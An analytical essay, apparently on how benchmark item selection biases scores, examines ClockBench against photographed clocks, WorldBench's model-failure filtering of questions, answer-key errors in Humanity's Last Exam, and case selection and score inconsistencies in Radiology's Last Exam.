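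GPT-4o's two scores do not show which set is harder either. It got 9 of ClockBench's 180 clocks right and 5 of the 62 clocks in photographs, and four of those five showed a time exactly on the hour. ClockBench also gave it credit for any impossible clocks it recognized. The two Qwen scores are nearly identical, but the model tested on ClockBench has about ten times as many parameters as the one tested on the photographs.

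The closest comparison is Llama 3.2, which scored lower on the photographs even though their scoring is more lenient. But it read the Edinburgh clocks correctly only at 6:00 and 12:00, and got the other fifty wrong. On the photographs, it came within two minutes of the correct minute 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Llama failed on almost everything, as CLIP did on Winoground, so its scores don't show which kind of clock is harder.

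### Which features occur on real clocks

In Safar's launch results, models were only 3.2% accurate on faces with Roman numerals and 4.5% accurate on those with "circular" numerals, according to The Decoder. Mirrored layouts, second hands and colourful backgrounds also lowered scores. Models did better on faces with Arabic numerals and basic dials, and best on clocks with only an hour hand, at 23.6%, helped by the wider margin for error. These figures do not isolate the effect of any single feature, because each of the 36 faces combines several.

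Choi and colleagues counted some of the same features in their photographs. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (trained it further) on 7,236 of the images, which raised its score on the test photographs from 1.4% to 46.2%. They report the fine-tuned model's accuracy by feature.

| Feature | Share of TickTockVQA's clocks | Fine-tuned Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic numerals | 43.9% | 48.2% |
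| Roman numerals | 34.0% | 46.8% |
| No numerals | 23.5% | 36.2% |
| Partly hidden or cut off | 3.2% | 37.3% |
| Flipped | 0.1% | 23.1% |

Roman numerals appear on a third of the clocks in the photographs and on almost half of the tower clocks, so Safar was right to include them. They barely reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy, perhaps because its training data included many of them. Dials without numerals are common too. Some are sold as design objects, and in *Telling Time*, Krzyzanowski (2025) describes one, the Museum Watch, whose designer removed the markings that help people read a dial.

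Mirrored clocks are the clearest case of a feature the benchmark overrepresents. Only 18 of the 12,483 images show one, about one in 700. If three of Safar's 36 faces were mirrored and a model failed on all of them, it would lose 8.3 points on the benchmark but only about 0.1 points on a set with the same share of mirrored clocks as the photographs. The fine-tuned model's 23.1% on mirrored clocks is a weak estimate because the test set has only about a dozen of them.

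### Do the invented faces overstate difficulty?

One reason to think so is that manufacturers want their clocks to be readable. *It's About Time* compares clock faces to printed fonts, since designers choose both to be readable. Safar had no such reason to make his faces clear. But a photograph can have glare, blur, an awkward angle or an object in front of the dial, which a computer-made face need not have. In terms of the bias formula, unusual faces change the case mix (the q's), and clean images can raise accuracy within each kind of case (the b's). The two effects have opposite signs, and we would need to measure them to know which is larger.

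Choi and colleagues' results suggest that photography makes clocks substantially harder for models to read. Their fine-tuned model read 62.7% of the clocks in graphics and illustrations, 50.6% of wall clocks, 44.7% of tower clocks and 28.0% of wristwatches. They attribute the low wristwatch score to small dials, reflections in the glass, blur, curved surfaces and overlapping hands. Drawn clocks were the easiest type, even though they were a small part of the training data.

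In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a million simple computer-drawn clocks. The model then read 18.3% of the test photographs correctly, counting answers with the two hands swapped as correct. Training on the 7,236 photographs instead gave 22.8% by the same measure. Skill with drawn clocks evidently carries over to photographs only in part, so a model's score on invented faces could also be higher than its score on real ones.

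TickTockVQA has selection biases of its own. Choi and colleagues inspected the images by hand and kept those that a person could interpret, which probably raises scores. They also removed many of the clocks showing 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements, which lowers the score of any model that defaults to 10:10. Photo collections also have a different mix of clocks from daily life. The full set has 1,913 tower clocks and 1,238 wristwatches, but most people look at a wristwatch far more often than at a tower clock. With half wristwatches and half wall clocks, the fine-tuned model's accuracy would be about 39% instead of 46%.

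The best evidence on the strongest current models comes from researchers who use them to read clocks for other purposes. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time. They chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the clocks because of those models' ClockBench scores, and checked the models' readings against those of a specialized clock reader and three people. Depending on who or what read them, 63% to 78% of the clocks had both hands within 6° of the requested position (one minute for the minute hand). Except by luck, a model can confirm the requested time only by reading the clock correctly, so both models must have done so for at least about 63% of these clocks. Their true accuracy is probably higher, since the generator made mistakes too. However,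 all the requested times were quarter hours, which makes the minute hand easier to guess.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, had GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model read more than 5,000 dials in generated pictures that look like photographs. The two models put 96% to 97% of the dials in the same category, such as "correct" or "10:10", with a tolerance of five minutes for the minute hand. This agreement does not show that the readings were accurate, and it is easier to reach when many of the clocks show 10:10. But Cazzaniga did not give the models the requested times. When the image generators had a drawing of the right hand positions to copy, the readings matched the requested times for all three clocks in a picture in 75% of cases on the main platform. Models that could not read clocks would not have matched the requested times that often.

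These pictures are easier to read than many real scenes. After an early test, Cazzaniga dropped pictures of watches on a wrist and dials without numerals because the dials were rotated or impossible to read. That left product shots of watches, wall clocks and alarm clocks. The two studies show that the best models of late 2026 can read upright dials in clear pictures, which is enough to reject the claim that models in general cannot read clocks. They do not show how those models would do on TickTockVQA's photographs.

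It is plausible that invented faces overstate how hard it is to read clear pictures of ordinary clocks, but the results from small models of 2024 and 2025 don't support this, because those models did about as badly on photographs. A proper test would give the same models matched clocks of both kinds and score them by one rule. *RealityBench* (2026) uses this design for tape measures. GPT-6 Sol read 36% of the synthetic tapes and 33% of the real ones to within an eighth of an inch, while Claude Opus 5 read 15% of the synthetic tapes and 23% of the real ones. GPT-6 Sol did better on synthetic images and Claude Opus 5 did better on real ones, which is a reason not to assume that either kind of clock image is harder.

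### Unfamiliar faces as a test of understanding

A defender of ClockBench could reply that it is meant to test whether a model understands how clocks work, not to represent ordinary clocks. Someone with that understanding can read a strange clock, as Safar's five participants mostly did, but a model that has only memorized common pictures cannot. On this view, ordinary photographs would be a worse test of understanding because a model could read them from memory.

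There is good evidence that recall is a problem. Six of the seven models in the Edinburgh test got 12:00 right, and none got 2:00, 4:00 or 5:00, although people find all four equally easy. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) examines whether GPT-4.1 had learned to read clocks or only patterns in its training data. According to Stanford HAI's summary, training on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved performance on familiar styles, but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

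The defence justifies unfamiliar clocks, but a clock can be unfamiliar without a mirrored dial. A model that has memorised only 10:10 and 12:00 will already misread an ordinary wall clock set to 4:37. Fu and colleagues' results show that even photographs can be unfamiliar to a model trained on drawings. The defence also changes the target population to every dial that a person could work out, and 36 faces that one person thought of are not a random sample of those either.

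A high ClockBench score in 2026 may also be weaker evidence of general understanding than the same score in 2025, because developers have had time to train for the test. Anyone can generate labelled clock faces in any quantity, and Illingworth thinks this is why scores rose once a benchmark existed. Safar has published only ten of the 180 clocks, which keeps the rest out of training data but does not stop a developer from training on thousands of similar ones.

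Keeping the clocks private also prevents an outside audit like the one that Diwan and colleagues did for Winoground. Outsiders cannot check the answer key, count how many faces are mirrored, or reweight the scores to match the clocks in photographs. Safar could make most of this possible without releasing any more images by publishing each face's features and every model's accuracy on that face.

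## WorldBench: questions revised until a leading model failed

WorldBench has 2,000 images with one multiple-choice question each, and annotators rewrote every question until at least one leading model got it wrong. The best model scored 64.0%, and part of the 36-point shortfall comes from this selection rule. Clinicians likewise picked the 32 patient cases in ClinEdge to defeat models, whereas Safar did not filter ClockBench against models.

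### Choosing the images and questions

In *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks cover many kinds of task but too few kinds of picture. They drew up a taxonomy of 2,000 visual concepts in seven domains: living things, objects, scenes, the digital world, academic subjects, documents (including charts and tables), and "agents" (robots, games and web tasks). They used a language model to generate most of the concepts, then pruned and merged the results. Examples include "crab", "comedy show", "isometric drawing" and "booking a flight".

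For nearly every concept, the researchers ran a web image search, usually looked at a few hundred results and picked one image. Search engines tend to return close-ups of a single object, so they favoured cluttered scenes with several objects. Only the robot images came from an existing dataset.

Annotators then wrote a four-option question about each image. The question did not have to be about the concept that had led to the image. One question asks which way the longest scratch on a pair of Crocs runs, and another asks what a red sign in the far distance indicates. Annotators tested each draft on three or four leading models and revised it until at least one failed. Newer models came out during the work, so the annotators used four sets of these filter models.

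| Model family | 321 questions | 352 questions | 779 questions | 542 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5-Thinking | GPT-5-Thinking | GPT-5-Thinking | GPT-5.4-Thinking |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Qwen | Qwen3-VL-Plus-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-Plus-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-Plus-Instruct | Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Instruct |
| Other | – | Seed1.6-Vision | Seed1.6-Vision | Kimi K2.5 |

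The counts add up to 1,994, six short of the stated total. Yin and colleagues tested 15 models on the finished benchmark, where chance accuracy is 25%. These are the results for nine of those models, with two of the seven domains shown separately.

| Model | Filter model? | All questions | Documents | Digital world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 64.0% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 61.8% | 72.7% | 66.9% |
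| Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Thinking | No | 59.3% | 60.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking (high effort) | No | 58.2% | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | No | 56.6% | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 53.7% | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking (low effort) | Yes | 53.0% | 61.6% | 58.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 52.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Instruct | Yes | 48.7% | 49.1% | 55.2% |

Yin and colleagues call the questions intuitive for humans but report no human baseline, only model results. If people scored 95%, most of Gemini's errors would be failures of vision or reasoning, whereas a human score of 75% would mean that many of the questions were ambiguous, wrongly keyed or hard to see.

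### Diversity and representativeness

To measure how varied the images are, Yin and colleagues took 1,000 from each of nine benchmarks and ran them through an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers. The variation among the lists can be split into separate directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, the two measures they used are:

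effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Both measures estimate how many directions the images vary in. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, both equal 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a second has the rest, they equal 1.38 and 1.22. WorldBench usually ranked first or second.

However, the result depends on the encoder. Yin and colleagues also compared the diversity of six large collections of training images. ImageNet ranked first when measured with DINO v3, an encoder whose own training data included ImageNet, but fourth with another encoder, SigLIP 2. Images seem to score as more diverse when the encoder was trained on similar ones.

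The researchers therefore also asked twelve volunteers to make 30 comparisons each, choosing the more varied of two panels of 100 images. They used the Bradley–Terry model to give each benchmark the score that best fit the votes. In this model, the probability of a vote for benchmark i over benchmark j is 1/(1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)), where θ is a benchmark's score. WorldBench got the highest score. The 360 votes come to only about ten for each pair of benchmarks, but they agree with the other measures.

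So the images are probably more varied than those of most other benchmarks. This doesn't make them representative, because that would require concepts to appear in the same proportions as in actual use. With one image per concept, "crab" counts as much as "shopping cart interface", although people may well send models far more screenshots than pictures of crabs. A set built to be diverse will usually give rare things too much weight.

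Suppose half of a user's images are documents and half belong to the digital world. Reweighting the domain scores to that mix raises Gemini 3.1 Pro from 64.0% to 72.6%. Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Thinking leads GPT-5.4 at high effort by 1.1 points on the whole benchmark, but trails it by about six points with this mix.

The diversity of the images had less effect on how WorldBench's ranking of models compares with those of other benchmarks. Yin and colleagues found that models' scores on WorldBench had an average correlation of 0.94 with their scores on three other benchmarks. They point out that this was the lowest average of the four, but it is still very high. They used only a handful of open models that differ a lot in ability, which tends to raise correlations. Yin and colleagues also warn that the images may reflect the biases of search engines and existing datasets, and that WorldBench results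 are not sufficient evidence that a model is safe or fair to deploy.

### What filtering does to a score

Filtering lowers scores even if the models and the items stay the same. Suppose four models each get 80% of a large pool of items right, and their mistakes are independent. All four are right on 0.8⁴ = 41% of the items. The filter removes those and keeps the other 59%, which includes every item that at least one model got wrong. Each model's mistakes were 20% of the pool and are now 0.20/0.59 = 34% of the kept items, so its expected score falls from 80% to 66%.

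A model that fails a share f of the pool fails f/K of the kept items, where K is the share of the pool that the filter keeps. K depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. If four models were each 80% accurate on the pool and all made the same mistakes, the filter would keep 20% of the items and every model would score zero. If no two models missed the same item, it would keep 80% and each model would score 75%. This is the highest average that four filter models can get under this rule, because each kept item was failed by at least one of them. Leading models learn from similar data and share many mistakes, so their actual average is probably below 66%.

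The four newest filter models average 54.6% on WorldBench, far below the 75% ceiling. If the models' mistakes were independent, four models with that score would have scored about 61% before filtering, so the rule would have lowered their scores by only six points. If their mistakes overlap, it lowered them more. A score on the annotators' first drafts would show how large the drop was, but Yin and colleagues do not report one.

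These figures also assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same item. In practice models choose their words partly at random, and a model that fails an item today may get it right tomorrow. Suppose that a model's chance of success varies from item to item, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its score on the whole pool is 50%. Now keep only the items that it fails on one attempt. Its score on that attempt is zero by construction, but the kept items include some that it usually gets right. An item with success rate p stays with probability 1 − p, so the expected score on a second attempt is

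∫ p(1 − p) dp / ∫ (1 − p) dp = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

The model's score rises from 0% to 33% even though the model has not improved. Testing each draft several times reduces the effect. If the model must fail an item n times in a row, its expected score on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2), or 17% after four failures.

Humanity's Last Exam has this problem in a mild form. It consists of 2,500 questions from almost a thousand experts, and about 14% include an image. Its selection rule is stricter than WorldBench's because it rejected questions that the filter models could answer. It kept multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, reports scores from 2.7% to 8.5% for the models that predate the exam's release.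 It calls the low scores "partially by design", attributes the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Since these scores are well below a third, most of the questions must have been too hard for those models.

### Revising instead of discarding

When all the models succeeded on an image, WorldBench's annotators kept the image and replaced the question. The mix of concepts therefore stayed as planned, and the selection affected only the questions. In the bias formula, the selection changed bₛ (the accuracy on the benchmark's cases of kind s) but not the shares qₛ, so reweighting can't correct for it.

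If new drafts were on average no harder than the old ones, revising would have the same effect as filtering. In the example with four independent models, 59% of drafts would pass, an annotator would need about 1.7 drafts per image, and the expected score would again be 66%. But annotators learn which questions models get wrong and can write the next draft accordingly, for example by replacing a question about what a photograph shows with one about a scratch or a distant sign. The cluttered images made this easier because they contain more small details to ask about.

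Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text-only case of this in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on each. One task was to work out whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. Longer expressions did not lower the score, so the researchers read one model's answers and found that it was solving the task with Python code. In the final version, parts of the expression can be statements in words or mathematics, which one line of Python can't evaluate. The new task may well test reasoning better, but the researchers designed it around that model's method, so it could be much easier or harder for other models.

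### Wrong answers in the key

A filter that keeps only the items a model fails removes most sound items but keeps those with a wrong answer key, because even a correct answer to them is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and the model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It fails 95 of those 950. It also fails all 50 items with a wrong key, assuming it never happens to give the wrong answer in the key. Items with a wrong key therefore make up 34% of its 145 failures, although they are only 5% of all items.

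The share depends on the selection rule and on how good the filter models are. In this table, 5% of the original items have a wrong answer key, and the models' mistakes on sound items are independent.

| Accuracy on sound items | Wrong keys if one model must fail | If at least one of four must fail | If all four must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| 80% | 21% | 8% | 97% |
| 90% | 34% | 13% | Over 99% |

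The last column is too pessimistic for real models because they tend to fail on the same hard items. But in general, a filter collects more errors as models improve, and a rule that requires every model to fail collects far more than WorldBench's rule does.

Humanity's Last Exam used the stricter rule, and audits found many errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, used an AI agent and human experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions, all without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, and the rest depended on interpretation. One disputed answer names oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it and predict that it would be a solid.

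The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's organizers later ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, and experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

Hasty review partly explains the error rate, but the filter could have produced a similar rate even if the question writers were fairly careful. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. If 5.4% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 29% of the 13,000. This calculation is rough because one question could account for several attempts and the audit covered only two subjects.

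In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 items in the exam. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect scores. On text-only items where they corrected the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%. Across all text-only items, GPT-5.2 gained ten percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro gained eight.

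These gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to help find and repair faulty items, so their corrections could favour answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and scores should rise when wrong answer keys that made models look worse than they were are corrected.

Filtering against a model can also leave items on which people disagree. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four text datasets against each of 18 models separately. Two of the datasets had separate judgements from five annotators for each item. In those two, the stronger the filter model, the less the annotators had agreed on the remaining items. The researchers could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

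Yin and colleagues knew about this risk and reviewed their questions several times. Volunteers from outside the annotation team looked for problems in 100 randomly chosen questions. The researchers drew general principles from the volunteers' findings and had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, check all the questions against them. They adopted its revisions only where they agreed with its reasons. When they agreed that a question had a problem but disagreed with the proposed fix, they rewrote the question themselves.

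This is a more thorough check than a few minutes per question, and checking the colour of a hat in a photograph takes no expertise, unlike checking a claim about snakeflies. WorldBench's key is therefore probably more accurate than that of Humanity's Last Exam. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 questions had problems or what share of errors remained after the review. An independent audit of a few hundred finished questions would give the second figure.

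### Fairness to the filter models

Suppose the example with four independent models included a fifth that was not used for filtering, was also 80% accurate, and made its own independent mistakes. Its expected score on the kept items would still be 80%, 14 points higher than the four equally accurate models. The filter removes only items that all four got right, so each loses the same number of correct answers and their order stays the same, at least on the answers used for filtering.

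*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* proves a general version of this. If the same answers are used to select items and to score models, including a model's answers in the selection can never raise its score. Its answer to an item affects the selection only when the other models' answers leave that item on the borderline. The item is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model passes it.

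The penalty shrinks as the number of filter models grows. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it was 8 to 9.5 points with four filter models, 4.1 with eight, and 0.4 with 96. About a third of the penalty remained when the same models answered the same tasks in a different prompt format. Models related to the filter models can also be penalized. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models of that family scored 0.66 points lower than comparable unrelated models. These figures are only a rough guide for WorldBench, because the experiments used text and code and kept tasks that fewer than half of the panel solved.

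Phang and colleagues found larger effects. Their method trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. When they filtered against a model and then tested a fully trained version of the same model, it fell several places in the ranking of 18. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and no model rose. They advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the models used to filter it.

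Yin and colleagues mark the filter models in their results, which is good practice, but they mark only the four that filtered the last 542 questions, or 27% of the total. An eight-point penalty on those questions would lower a model's overall score by about two points. But earlier GPT, Gemini and Qwen models filtered the other questions, while no Claude or Grok model filtered any. The filter could easily explain Claude Opus 4.7's 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 at low effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first despite any penalty, so a fairer set of questions would probably widen its lead over Claude.

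The Thinking version of Qwen3.5-VL-Plus leads the Instruct version by 10.6 points, but this gap is harder to interpret. Part of it must come from reasoning, since GPT-5.4 also gained accuracy when the researchers let it reason. However, the Instruct version was a filter model and the Thinking version wasn't, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of reasoning.

### The case for filtering

The main argument for filtering is that easy items can't show which of two models is better if both get them right. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and on BIG-Bench Hard, the predecessor of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts the argument in a formal model, in which an item separates leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. As models improve, more of a fixed benchmark's information comes from its hardest items.

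Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, another gets 880, and they share 800 correct answers. If those 800 items are removed, the first model gets 100 of the remaining 200 right and the second gets 80. The difference is still 20 items, so the shorter test compares these two models just as well. It also costs a fifth as much to run, and annotators can spend five times as long checking each item.

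Filtering can also make a benchmark too hard to rank models reliably. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most of the models Phang and colleagues tested scored between 80% and 90%. After they filtered the dataset against a strong model, no model exceeded 45%, and random guessing would score 33%. In such a narrow range, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. WorldBench avoids this problem because its scores run from 34.6% to 64.0%, which leaves room for both weaker and stronger models.

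The argument justifies using filtered items to compare models and track their progress, but not treating 64% as the share of ordinary visual questions that Gemini gets right. If researchers only filtered the items and recorded how many they removed, anyone could recover the filter models' original scores. In the example with 1,000 items, adding the 800 removed items to the first model's 100 correct answers gives its original score of 90%. For revised questions like WorldBench's, the closest equivalent would be to publish the first drafts and the models' answers to them.

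## Radiology's Last Exam: fifty difficult scans chosen by two radiologists

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a benchmark of 50 medical images, each with one correct diagnosis. Two radiologists chose cases they judged difficult, whereas WorldBench's annotators revised a question until a model failed it. In RadLE's first results, from September 2025, qualified radiologists scored 83%, radiology trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. Because the radiologists chose difficult cases, GPT-5's accuracy on a hospital's ordinary scans could be far from 30%.

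### How the two radiologists chose the cases

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected cases from radiologists and residents (doctors training in the specialty) at several institutions. Two board-certified radiologists, each with more than five years of experience, independently reviewed all the submissions and picked 50. These comprise 24 CT images (cross-sections of the body made with X-rays), 13 MRI images (made with magnetic fields) and 13 ordinary X-rays. The study does not report how many submissions the reviewers rejected.

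Each case had to be complex and of a kind seen in regular practice or board exams, and both reviewers had to have encountered it in the previous five years. It also needed a single, unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone, without laboratory results or a comparison of several types of scan. The study's examples include Joubert syndrome (a rare brain malformation), a parasitic cyst in the heart, and a dislocated joint at the top of the shoulder.

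Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per image, with no patient history. Graders who did not know whose answer they were marking gave one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct diagnosis. The researchers ran each model three times through its public website in August 2025. They prompted the models to give the most specific diagnosis and not to express uncertainty.

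### Which rules make the cases harder or easier

Datta and colleagues call the set deliberately spectrum-biased and say they built it to test the limits of models, not to represent a routine case mix. Rare diseases are hard for anyone who has seldom seen them, and they also lower the scores of models that favor common diagnoses. GPT-5 tended to diagnose unusual chest cases as pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or another acute condition, probably because public datasets contain many examples of these conditions. A guess of pneumonia will often be right for ordinary patients with an abnormal chest scan, but it will usually be wrong in a set chosen for complexity.

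The lack of a history also makes the cases harder, because a radiologist normally knows the patient's age and symptoms and can often look at earlier scans. Whether the missing history is a flaw depends on the target population. Suvrankar Datta, the lead author, told the medical podcast ReachMD that the group wanted to know what happens when patients photograph one of their scans and ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. A single image with little or no history is realistic for that use, but the concentration of difficult diagnoses is unrealistic because patients with ordinary fractures and infections can also ask chatbots.

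Using one image per case could raise or lower the score. A CT or MRI examination usually consists of many images, and a reader who sees only one loses the information in the adjacent images. But whoever prepared the case has already found an image that shows the disease, which is a large part of a radiologist's work. One brain MRI apparently even had an arrow on it, since the published reasoning of three models refers to one.

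Requiring one unambiguous diagnosis makes the cases easier by removing unclear scans. Kohn and colleagues suspected the same effect in two of the ultrasound studies. But one foot image did not fully meet the requirement, because two pairs of bones had fused abnormally. GPT-5 identified both fusions in its reasoning but named only one in its answer. Datta and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which required a single diagnosis.

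Every case also seems to show a disease, since each one needed a diagnosis. Many scans in ordinary practice are normal, and radiologists have to recognize them as normal. RadLE cannot measure how often a model reports disease in healthy people. This is a concern because GPT-5 described multiple cysts in a pair of normal kidneys while missing the real problem, a swelling where the ureter enters the bladder.

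Some of the rules affect people and models differently. If both reviewers had seen a condition within five years, other radiologists with similar training probably had too, which would raise the human baseline. Datta and colleagues also wanted cases that separate novices from experts, so some of the gap between radiologists and trainees comes from the selection, and the gap is probably smaller on routine scans.

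A benchmark built by these rules very likely overstates how hard it is to read an abnormal scan, and it doesn't measure how hard it is to recognize a normal one.

### Reweighting by type of scan

The study reports accuracy separately for the three types of scan.

| Reader | All 50 cases | 95% interval | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
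| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The trainees' overall score is lower than their score on any of the three types, which is impossible for an average. The models' overall scores are consistent with their scores by type, so GPT-5's scores can be reweighted.

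Almost half of RadLE's cases are CT images, the type on which GPT-5 does worst, but hospitals take far more X-rays than CT scans. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) counts 23.4 million X-rays, 8.8 million CT scans and 5.0 million MRI scans between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Type of scan | Share of RadLE | Share of the NHS total for these three types | GPT-5's accuracy |
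|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 26% | 62.9% | 31% |
| CT | 48% | 23.6% | 22% |
| MRI | 26% | 13.5% | 45% |

With RadLE's mix of scans, GPT-5's accuracy is 0.26 × 31 + 0.48 × 22 + 0.26 × 45 = 30.3%. With the NHS mix, it is 0.629 × 31 + 0.236 × 22 + 0.135 × 45 = 30.8%. The NHS counts for 2025/26 are provisional, but the final counts for 2024/25, from NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025), also give 30.8%.

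GPT-5's overall accuracy barely changes, although the share of X-rays more than doubles. Its accuracy on X-rays is close to its average, and the loss from having fewer MRI images roughly offsets the gain from having fewer CT images. Other models' scores change more. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 28.7% to 25.4%, which widens GPT-5's lead over it from 1.6 points to 5.4. But most of that change depends on 13 X-rays, on which the two models differ by about one case.

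A different mix of these scan types could not change the overall result much, because any weighted average of 22%, 31% and 45% lies between 22% and 45%. RadLE has no ultrasound cases, although ultrasound accounts for 23% of all NHS imaging tests.

The reweighting treats RadLE's 13 X-rays as typical of the 23.4 million that the NHS took, but two radiologists chose them for being complex. The radiologists selected for difficulty within each type of scan, and reweighting can't correct that, just as it can't for WorldBench's revised questions.

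Suppose that cases as hard as RadLE's make up 5% of a hospital's work, and that GPT-5 gets 30% of them right. Its overall accuracy would be 77.5% (0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 80%) if it got 80% of the remaining cases right, but only 39.5% if it got 40% of them right. The hard cases contribute 1.5 points to either total, so measuring accuracy on them more precisely would hardly narrow this range.

Only scores on routine scans could narrow it, and the study has none. Datta and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, recognized the disease in only 35% of emergency radiology cases. They also cite a score of 59% for OpenAI's o1 on exam-format questions from the Case of the Day series of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). We can't tell from either figure how GPT-5 would do on ordinary scans, but the first is a reason not to assume that everything outside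 RadLE is easy for models.

### The trainees' score and the claim about Gemini 3 Pro

Weighting the trainees' scores by the number of cases of each scan type gives (24 × 57 + 13 × 58 + 13 × 53) / 50 = 56.2%, eleven points above the reported 45%. Their scores by organ system range from 52% to 59% and average about 55%, which also contradicts the reported figure. The radiologists' scores by scan type average 86.5%, 3.5 points above the reported 83%. For all five models, the averages match the reported totals after rounding, so the error seems to be specific to the human results.

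Radiology's Last Exam also gives two inconsistent breakdowns of its cases by organ system. The dataset description lists ten paediatric cases and seven of the heart and chest, while the results list six and nine. The counts for the other four systems differ as well, although both versions add up to 50.

Some of the scores by organ system also cannot be plain averages. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 1% on gastrointestinal cases, of which there are eight or nine. The lowest possible average above zero, from half a point on one case in one of the three runs, would round to 2% with either count. GPT-5's scores for the six systems all fall between 27% and 33%, a much narrower range than one would expect from groups of six to ten cases. A statistical model that pulls small groups towards the overall average could explain both oddities. The researchers list software for such models but describe the figures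 as mean accuracies.

The abstract and main results give the trainees' score as 45%, but the breakdowns by scan type and organ system both imply about 55%. There appears to be no corrected version of the study, and it is hard to tell which figure is right. The September 2025 conclusion holds either way, since the trainees scored well above GPT-5's 30%.

The choice of figure matters more for a claim the same group made two months later. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested Google's new model on the same 50 cases, with the same prompt and grading rules. The model scored 51% in a single run through a Google website. Three runs through the API, the interface for programmers, averaged 57% (29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50). The post compares these results with 45% for trainees and calls Gemini the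 first general-purpose model to surpass them.

If the trainees really scored 56%, Gemini roughly matched them. Its website result of 51% is five points lower. Its API average is less than one point higher, a difference of under half a case, and one of the three API runs is below 56%. Even if the trainees scored the reported 45%, the website result is only three cases better and lies within their interval of 39% to 52%. The API result is stronger evidence, but the comparison still involves only four trainees.

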